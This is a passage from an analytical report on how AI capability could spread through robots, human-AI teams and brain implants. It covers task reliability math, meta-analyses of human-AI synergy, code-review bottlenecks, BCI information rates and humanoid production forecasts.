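Hands also wear out, because their motors, wiring and sensors are packed into a small space that bends constantly and bumps into things. According to the investment-research site Sacra, Figure learned lessons about reliability when its robots worked in a BMW factory, particularly about the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which it redesigned for its next robot. Better software can't make up for broken hardware, and every repair adds to the cost of the robot's work.

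A larger battery lets a humanoid work longer between charges, but the extra weight takes more energy to carry and makes a fall more dangerous. Brooks points out that a robot twice the size of today's would have eight times the harmful energy. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its volume by eight, so its mass and its energy at a given speed also increase eightfold.

Strength is also a safety problem, because an arm that can lift a patient can injure one, and a humanoid may have to move its limbs suddenly to keep its balance. Factories can keep people away from the robot, but a family can't do this in its kitchen. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* mentions the extra barriers that BMW installed for its humanoid. A lighter, weaker or slower robot would be safer but could do less. Brooks expects successful "humanoids" to have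 wheels and several arms instead, and the Reflex robot, which has wheels and pincers, is already closer to that design than to a human shape.

### Why demonstrations run ahead of paid work

Suppose a chore has *n* steps and the robot completes each with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the chore, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{n}$$

A robot that completes each step with 99% reliability will finish a 50-step chore about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% increases that to about 95%. An observer would hardly notice a per-step improvement of less than one percentage point, but it reduces failed chores from 39% to 5%.

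A company that wants to film a demonstration needs only one success. At 61%, it will get one in fewer than two attempts on average, and the video will look the same as one of a robot that never fails. A customer who gives the robot ten such chores a day would see about four failures daily. At 99.9% per step, that falls to about one every two days, which may still be too many if a failure means broken glass or an injured child. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that Generalist thinks some tasks need success rates above 99% before a robot is useful.

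The formula is too pessimistic about robots that can correct their mistakes. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and also notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective reliability per step is

$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.999$$

and its success rate for the whole chore rises from 61% to 95%. Learning to recover can therefore be worth as much as a tenfold reduction in mistakes. This is why Astra's ability to try again after a missed grasp matters so much, and why Figure emphasizes that Helix 2.5 steps back or walks around the bed to fix a bad fold. Recovery takes time, though, and it can't repair a broken plate.

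Slowness is a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but notes that a robot can work 20 hours a day and that speed matters less in a house when nobody is home.

The way a job divides into steps also helps explain where robots already earn money. Ambi's figures imply that each machine sorts about 520 packages an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person then helps. If a machine drops three an hour, it succeeds with about 99.4% of its packages. With the same reliability at each step, a robot would complete a 50-step chore only about 74% of the time. That reliability is good enough in a warehouse because each package is a separate job, a dropped parcel usually does little harm, and someone is nearby to pick it up.

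## Whether a human in the loop adds capability or limits it

A worker who picks up the parcels a sorting machine drops clearly adds capability, because the machine can't pick them up itself. It is harder to tell whether a person improves software that can already do the whole task. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, a program reads 90% correctly, and the doctor using the program reads 85% correctly (illustrative figures). The program has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get better results from the program alone.

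Researchers use "augmentation" to mean that a person working with an AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is a good reason to give people AI tools. But the claim that the most capable system will be a person joined to a machine requires synergy.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

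$$g \approx \frac{\text{team's mean score} - \text{baseline's mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Human-AI teams beat unaided people by 0.64, a medium to large gain. They scored 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone, a small loss but unlikely to be due to chance.

Teams did worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). There were only 34 results for creative tasks, however, and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

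Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Teams did 0.46 better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. One group of researchers found both a gain and a loss using the same experimental design. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

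If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - (1 - h)(1 - a)$$

where *h* and *a* are their separate accuracies. This gives 95% for the birds and 88% for the hotel reviews. A person who always knew whom to trust would reach these figures, so both teams had room to beat their better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, teams will find synergy harder to achieve as AI improves, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

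Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis, limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found a similar pattern, with human-AI teams beating unaided people by 0.53 but doing worse than the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. The analysis also excludes work that hasn't passed peer review, so it is slow to reflect the newest models.

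Teams in the newer studies did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier explanation. In more than 95% of the earlier human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance.

These averages count against the common assumption that adding a person to a good system can't make it worse. They don't refute the case for integration, because its advocates need only the *best* system to include a person, and results varied so much that some teams did beat both partners. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher also makes the standard slightly too high, since luck affects which partner scores higher.

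### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing together. A year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

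In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament was open to people, chess engines and any combination of the two. Teams that included people beat the strongest engines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and were skilled at getting the engines to examine difficult positions more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than either a strong player or a strong machine. The result was an example of synergy because the amateurs were far weaker than the engines but still improved on the engines' play.

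The advantage lasted for some years. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams reportedly won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. Engines have since become so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. (This makes it hard to prove that people add nothing, because a slightly better team can't win against nearly perfect play.)

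Human help therefore remained useful for well over a decade after a machine first beat the world champion. That supports Licklider's expectation of a long interim and his concession that it would end. The interim could last longer in law or management, where the rules are less clear and software can't practice against itself millions of times. It could also be shorter, because general models are improving at many kinds of work at once.

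### Programmers and their agents

Software development offers better evidence about current work, although most studies measure only augmentation. In a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

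Those tools date from February to June 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They are also probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could do in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. METR therefore considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, though it thinks AI probably made programmers faster by early 2026.

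In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and tripled their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

None of this shows whether the AI would have done as well without the programmer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes figures on the company's own researchers, comes closer to answering that. It reports that, among successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. People also chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. This suggests people were adding capability even at a company with some of the best models. But a researcher may intervene to save time or because she has changed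 her mind, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without her. It also covers work only up to July, before Astra's release.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Adding agents speeds up only the part of a project that agents can do. If people must do a share *h* of the original work, and agents do the rest *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

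$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

If *h* is 10%, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if the agents finish instantly. A person can therefore be essential to the result and still limit the project's speed.

### When people can't keep up with checking

At one software company, review became the bottleneck within a year. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

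The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on around three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

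The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. One explanation is that much of the human review had added little, so the company could drop it safely. Another is that reversals are too crude a measure, since they miss bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues can't rule out this second explanation. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its doubling of output is probably near the upper end of what firms can expect.

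Broader data suggest that quality can decline. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes figures from the analytics company Faros AI showing that, among 22,000 developers, review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

A simple calculation shows how quickly reading alone becomes impossible. Suppose an agent writes 750,000 words a day, or about 520 words a minute around the clock. A person reading at 240 words a minute, close to the average for adults reading nonfiction in English, would need

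$$\frac{750{,}000 \text{ words}}{240 \text{ words/minute}} = 3{,}125 \text{ minutes} \approx 52 \text{ hours}$$

Reading one agent's output would take six or seven people eight hours a day, with no time left to test claims or look up sources. A single reader could cover about 15% of the text, so if she picked passages at random, she would have at most a 15% chance of seeing any one serious mistake.

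She could do much better if another program showed her where to look. If it flagged a tenth of the text and that tenth contained 90% of the mistakes (again, illustrative figures), she could read the flagged passages in just over five hours. Her judgement would still improve the result, but the team would depend on the program to find the other mistakes. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI will eventually both write and review academic papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it.

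Human reviewers still notice different things from AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. They also repeated one another far more than human reviewers did. But about 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so a purely human panel would also have missed many valid points.

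The organizers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, tried adding AI reviews on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4% of those surveyed thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Using both kinds of reviewer produces more criticisms, but neither study shows that it leads to better decisions about which papers to publish.

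### How a brain-computer interface works

If people limit the team by communicating too slowly, a direct connection to the brain might help. In one common design, surgeons implant about 100 tiny electrodes in a part of the brain that plans or controls movement. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to communicate.

A computer then has to work out what the spikes mean. The user tries to move a cursor to a series of known targets while the computer records the activity at each electrode. From these examples it learns a decoder, which in a simple case is

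$$\mathbf{v} = W\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **f** lists how often each electrode has recently detected a spike, **v** is the cursor's intended velocity, and the computer chooses *W* and **b** to fit the examples. Once the decoder is running, the user watches the cursor and corrects its errors, much as they would with a mouse.

To decode speech, a neural network converts the brain activity that accompanies attempted speech into probabilities for different speech sounds, and a language model finds the words that fit them best. This lets people communicate in sentences even if they can't move their mouths.

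Researchers often measure cursor control by having the user select squares on a grid. With *N* squares, the rate in bits a second is

$$B = \frac{(\text{correct selections} - \text{wrong selections}) \times \log_2(N - 1)}{\text{seconds}}$$

In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first participant had reached 8.0 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Devices that don't require surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second for a headband and 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse. The tests differed, so Neuralink's figures aren't directly comparable with these.

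Language rates are easier to compare in words per minute. The last column of the table is calculated at five characters per word and one bit per character, without accounting for errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, UC Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
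| Speech implant, UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended speed for narration | 160 | 13 |

The two fastest implants got about a quarter of words wrong when users had a large vocabulary. The Davis system got less than 3% wrong, but it was slower. Speeds rose so quickly between 2021 and 2023 that later systems may well be faster. These devices can greatly help someone who has lost the ability to speak, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

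### The ten-bit limit and its critics

Even much better implants might not make people much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of about 1,000 possibilities.

Their estimate for an advanced typist is

$$2 \ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5 \ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1 \ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10 \ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

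An English character carries only about one bit because readers can usually guess what comes next. Slow fingers don't seem to be the main reason for the limit. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube before covering their eyes and solving it. One champion memorized an arrangement containing about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, while hardly having to move.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the color-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of this before it affects what a person does. They therefore predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits a second, and could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around this limit.

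The number is approximate. Zheng and Meister's list ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. It includes one study's figure of 39 for speech, three times their estimate for narration, largely because the result depends on how predictable language is assumed to be. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts the limit at less than 50 bits a second. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants, but the higher figure is a fair reading of the same evidence. Even 50 bits a second would be a tiny fraction of what the senses take in.

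The rate at which people process information may not be fixed either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* found that people process more information when a moving target becomes harder to follow, whereas classic experiments on simple choices had suggested a constant rate.

A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a vastly higher rate. He still found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters for an implant that controls a robot body, but much less for one meant to help a person think alongside an AI.

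People may also think faster than they can act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so these can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. But he doubts that reading such a stream would speed up communication much. An implant might detect a word that someone is considering, reading silently or deliberately holding back, but she would still need time to decide which of these words she wanted to say. More electrodes can reduce errors and let software guess her intentions sooner, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

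Bits also count the distinctions a person makes without measuring how much each one matters. A researcher who cancels a useless experiment may transmit a single bit and save a month of computing. People can therefore remain valuable alongside much faster machines if they make a few important decisions and leave the rest to software.

Bostrom's point about the brain's own processing still applies to someone who has to check everything. Even if an implant sent her the agent's 750,000 words in a minute, she would need about 52 hours to read them, unless the implant also helped her understand them faster.

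## How fast each route can spread

A company that wants more AI agents can start them in minutes if it has the chips to run them. Hiring and training people to check the agents' work takes months. Robots take longer still, because somebody has to build, install and repair each one. The route therefore strongly affects how soon a working system changes the rest of the economy.

### Software and its chips

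Copying a model onto another computer is quick and costs almost nothing. No robot has spread nearly as fast as ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 and now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people worldwide.

Weekly users are a poor measure of how much work AI is doing, though. Many people can share the same chips because each uses them only briefly, whereas an agent that works all day needs them continuously. If 1.2 billion weekly users kept the model busy for an average of ten minutes each (an illustrative figure), about 1.2 million would be using it at any one moment. Anthropic's internal platform runs roughly 30,000 agents at one time, a count of simultaneous use that can't be compared directly with a weekly total.

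Every running copy also needs electricity. If each used one kilowatt (again an illustrative figure) for its share of the chips and cooling, a million copies would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has millions of copies, so it could need the output of several reactors.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips each agent needs. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumes that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the chips that run 30,000 agents today could run 270,000 equally capable ones in two years. But developers may use much of the gain to run larger models or give them more computing time per task.

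### People and implants

The loosest form of human-machine integration spreads almost as fast as software, since anyone who drafts a letter with ChatGPT is taking part. Changing how people work is slower. The software company that asked its engineers to double their output needed most of a year, even with unlimited budgets for AI tools. New employees also have to learn for themselves what their colleagues already know about working with AI.

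Implants are spreading even more slowly. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that Neuralink implanted its device in three people in 2024 and had 21 participants by late January 2026. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it had more than 30 by November. Other trials, including those of the university speech implants, add to the total, but it is still very small.

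Regulators had not approved Neuralink's device for sale anywhere by the end of October. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek approval. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. A surgical robot already inserts the electrodes, so a shortage of surgeons may slow the device's spread less than the need to show that it is safe and useful.

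Going from 30 people to a million would take about 15 doublings. Even if the number doubled every year, that would take until about 2041, and Neuralink's growth since January has been somewhat slower. Its trials are also all for people with paralysis or lost speech, so use by healthy people who want to think alongside an AI would need separate approval.

### How many humanoids there are

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most of these machines repeat a fixed job, and very few are humanoids.

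Analysts disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations. IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000, while Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted around 13,000. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) gives the federation's much lower figure of 7,000. The federation leaves out consumer and military robots, and requires a humanoid to work autonomously. Its definition does not require legs, which is contentious in the industry. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, complains that its rival AgiBot counts robots on wheels.

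The growth in humanoid robot shipments is less in doubt. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 above 22,000. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. Counterpoint had projected more than 50,000 for the year, and shipments will pass 50,000 if the fourth quarter matches the third.

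Few of these robots do the work that people imagine. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection or research. El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives the shares in detail:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data collection and research | 27% |
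| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Factories and warehouses together therefore received about 3,900 humanoids. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, which assigns more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications". Both claims may be right, since a robot rented out to dance at trade fairs is in commercial use. But the 70% figure is probably higher than the share of shipped robots that do useful labor.

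In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops, pharmacies and reception desks. ITHome reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The reason for buying matters for forecasts because a company that buys robots to entertain visitors or record data may stop buying them once the novelty wears off or it has enough recordings.

General AI could use robots other than humanoids. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Better software could reach some existing machines quickly, but hardware would still limit them, since a vacuum cleaner has no hands and a factory arm usually has a gripper designed for one job.

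### Prices, installation and repairs

Robots are getting cheaper quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Part of that drop may come from customers choosing smaller models, such as Unitree's main seller, the G1, so the price of a robot of a given size and strength may have fallen less. 1X sells early access to its NEO home robot for $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News.

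Robots take time to install after they are bought. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes an AgiBot factory project in which the first workstation took about four months to start working and later ones took one to two weeks each. At the later pace, one crew could install 26 to 52 workstations a year. If each workstation had one robot, installing 50,000 robots a year would take about 1,000 to 2,000 crews.

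AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026 but shipped 9,700 in the first half. Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) puts its share of worldwide humanoid shipments in the third quarter at 28.8%, or about 4,600 robots. AgiBot would have to ship over 25,000 more in the last three months of the year to reach the low end of that range. The company told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that making a prototype and setting up supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

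The best-documented factory trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group says that Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, helping to build over 30,000 cars in ten months. That is about one part every 50 seconds. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the trial used two robots.

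BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. On that schedule, a single robot would work about 2,200 hours in ten months, well above the 1,250 hours the company reports. The full shifts may have started partway through that period, or the robots may have stood idle for part of each day. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* gives the goals as placing more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift with no human intervention. It reports few hardware failures and attributes problems with the forearm electronics to heat.

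Figure AI announced in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that it was retiring the F.02. BMW Group is now preparing a project with its successor, Figure 03. So the trial went well enough for BMW to continue, but with a new machine rather than a fleet of the old one. The federation's secretary general says that carmakers are still running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant.

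Factories have good reasons to adopt humanoid robots slowly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a factory with 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99% reliability.

### From 50,000 a year to 100 million

To see what exponential growth would require, suppose the world eventually wants 100 million humanoids a year, slightly more than the number of cars it makes now. The number of doublings needed from a starting output *s* is

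$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{s}\right)$$

Starting from 20,000 a year, which was roughly the level of 2025, this gives about 12 doublings. Starting from 2026's expected 50,000, it gives 11. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Pace | Doubling time | 100 million a year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 6 months | End of 2031 |
| Growth from 2025 to 2026 continues | About 7 months | Early 2033 |
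| Doubling every year | 12 months | 2037 |
| Growth implied by IDC's forecast continues | About 14 months | 2039 |

The disagreement over how many humanoids exist hardly matters here, because starting with half as many adds only one doubling. A small difference in the doubling time matters much more.

IDC expects more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, Smart Analytics Global about half a million, and Bank of America 1.2 million. Doubling every year would give 800,000, in the middle of this range. None of these firms has much of a track record with such forecasts. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments in 2026, far more than now seems likely. Counterpoint predicted after 2025 that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. In early 2026, about 18% went to factories and warehouses.

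Denain and Rivière distrust the recent six-month doubling because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers don't need them for productive work. They asked how fast output could grow if humanoids became good enough by the end of 2027 for demand to be practically unlimited. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Doubling every six months would bring output to about 26 million a year by then, so the fastest row of the table looks too fast, at least while ordinary people run the factories.

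### Robots that build robots

Growth could speed up if robots helped make more robots. This is the central idea of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, in which AI first directs human workers, then replaces them with robots, and finally uses very small machines.

Forethought thinks workers directed by AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, and the extra output would include the robots that replace those workers. Once robots mine the materials, make the parts, assemble new robots and build the factories, Forethought estimates the industry could double in size about once a year with present technology. Very small machines would copy themselves much faster. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling in only a week.

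Replacing workers with robots is the most important step in the argument. In today's economy, a company can double its machines but can't double the country's population, so each additional machine eventually adds less. If robots are the workers, the industry can double its workers and machines together, and its output should double too. This alone would produce steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if robots also become cheaper to make as the industry gains experience.

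Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 20% less time than the one before (illustrative figures). Then *n* doublings take

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{n-1} = 5\,(1 - 0.8^{n}) \text{ years}$$

The 11 doublings from 50,000 to 100 million would take about 4.6 years instead of 11. The formula also implies unlimited doublings within five years, which is impossible. Something must eventually slow the process, and the dispute is about how soon.

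### Todd's estimate

Todd reaches a similar conclusion by looking at costs and car factories. He starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, with 10,000 made a year. In many industries, cost falls by about 20% whenever production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the price to around $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks it could eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make.

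A $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance might double this, and electricity adds about three cents. Todd estimates that running the AI will initially cost up to $10 an hour, but expects this to become negligible within six years. The bottle test with Astra cost $12.72 for about four minutes, or roughly $190 an hour. If that cost fell threefold each year, it would take almost three years to reach Todd's initial $10. His estimate better suits specialized robot models, which are already far cheaper to run.

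If robots could really replace people at these prices, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion a year. The world makes about 90 million cars annually, at 1,500 kg each. If car plants switched to robots weighing 80 kg and worked half as efficiently by weight, they could make

$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \text{ kg} \times 0.5}{80 \text{ kg}} \approx 840 \text{ million robots a year}$$

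Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the switch could take less than five years. He notes that without car plants, growing from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years of annual doublings, but guesses that superintelligent AI could make such growth two to ten times faster. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *How quickly could robots scale up*, expects a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

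Todd's calculation of how much metal car plants process helps rule out a shortage of steel, but it is weak evidence that the plants could make robots. A car factory has presses, paint shops and welding lines, but a humanoid depends on small, precise parts that a car mostly lacks. Todd acknowledges that one of these parts might become the bottleneck and asks people who know about manufacturing for advice.

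Five years also looks too short by historical standards. Growing from 50,000 to a billion in five years means multiplying output by more than seven every year. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war or another emergency suddenly increased demand. Annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. American synthetic rubber grew fastest, at 4.65-fold a year, and building that industry from almost nothing still took four years. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than synthetic rubber, so companies might try harder, but wartime governments could order whole industries to convert.

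### Parts, factories, minerals and permits

The scarcest parts at present are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for strength. Most components, including cameras, bearings and batteries, are plentiful. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers got the world's entire supply of each part, they could build the following number of humanoids a year:

| Part | Humanoids a year |
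|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The first figure comes from dividing an output of 3 million planetary reducers a year by the six used in each robot. This assumes the robots have simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators per hand, and if other companies copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more.

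These limits can loosen. Reducer production doesn't need clean rooms as chip production does, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in it. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were strong enough. Making 100 million humanoids a year would require 200 times today's output, and Todd's figure of a billion a year would require 2,000 times.

Building enough factories to make 10 million humanoid robots a year would be a large but manageable task for the world economy. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 people to run the plants. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries. However, the estimate of floor space rests on a target that Agility, an American robot maker, has set for its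 factory. The factory was designed to make 10,000 robots a year and makes between 150 and 500. Denain and Rivière assume it can reach 6,000. If it never made more than 500, producing 10 million humanoids a year would take 12 times as much space.

Minerals are unlikely to be the first limit on how fast robots spread. A billion robots of 80 kg each would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the 135 million tonnes of cars the world makes each year. Materials such as the rare earths in motor magnets could run short sooner, because opening a mine takes years. Mineral supply becomes a more serious limit if robots keep doubling their numbers, since they can dig faster but can't create new deposits.

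Permits could slow growth at any stage. Drones and self-driving cars spread while regulators were still writing the rules, but industrial humanoids must meet existing safety requirements for factory machines. The International Federation of Robotics has also reported US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on foreign-produced advanced robotic devices. Chinese companies make more than 97% of the world's humanoids, so strict import limits could hold back American buyers even if China had robots to spare.

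Robots that build robots would ease the shortage of workers first. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded Pantograph, thinks that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like it. But final assembly is only one step, and The Industrial Explosion also requires robots to make the reducers, build the factory and maintain the mine. As long as people have to do any essential part of this, the industry can grow only as fast as they can do it. Denain and Rivière expect the feedback from robots building robots to become important eventually, but only after companies have deployed many capable robots, so it helps least in the early years, when output is smallest.

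### How the routes depend on one another

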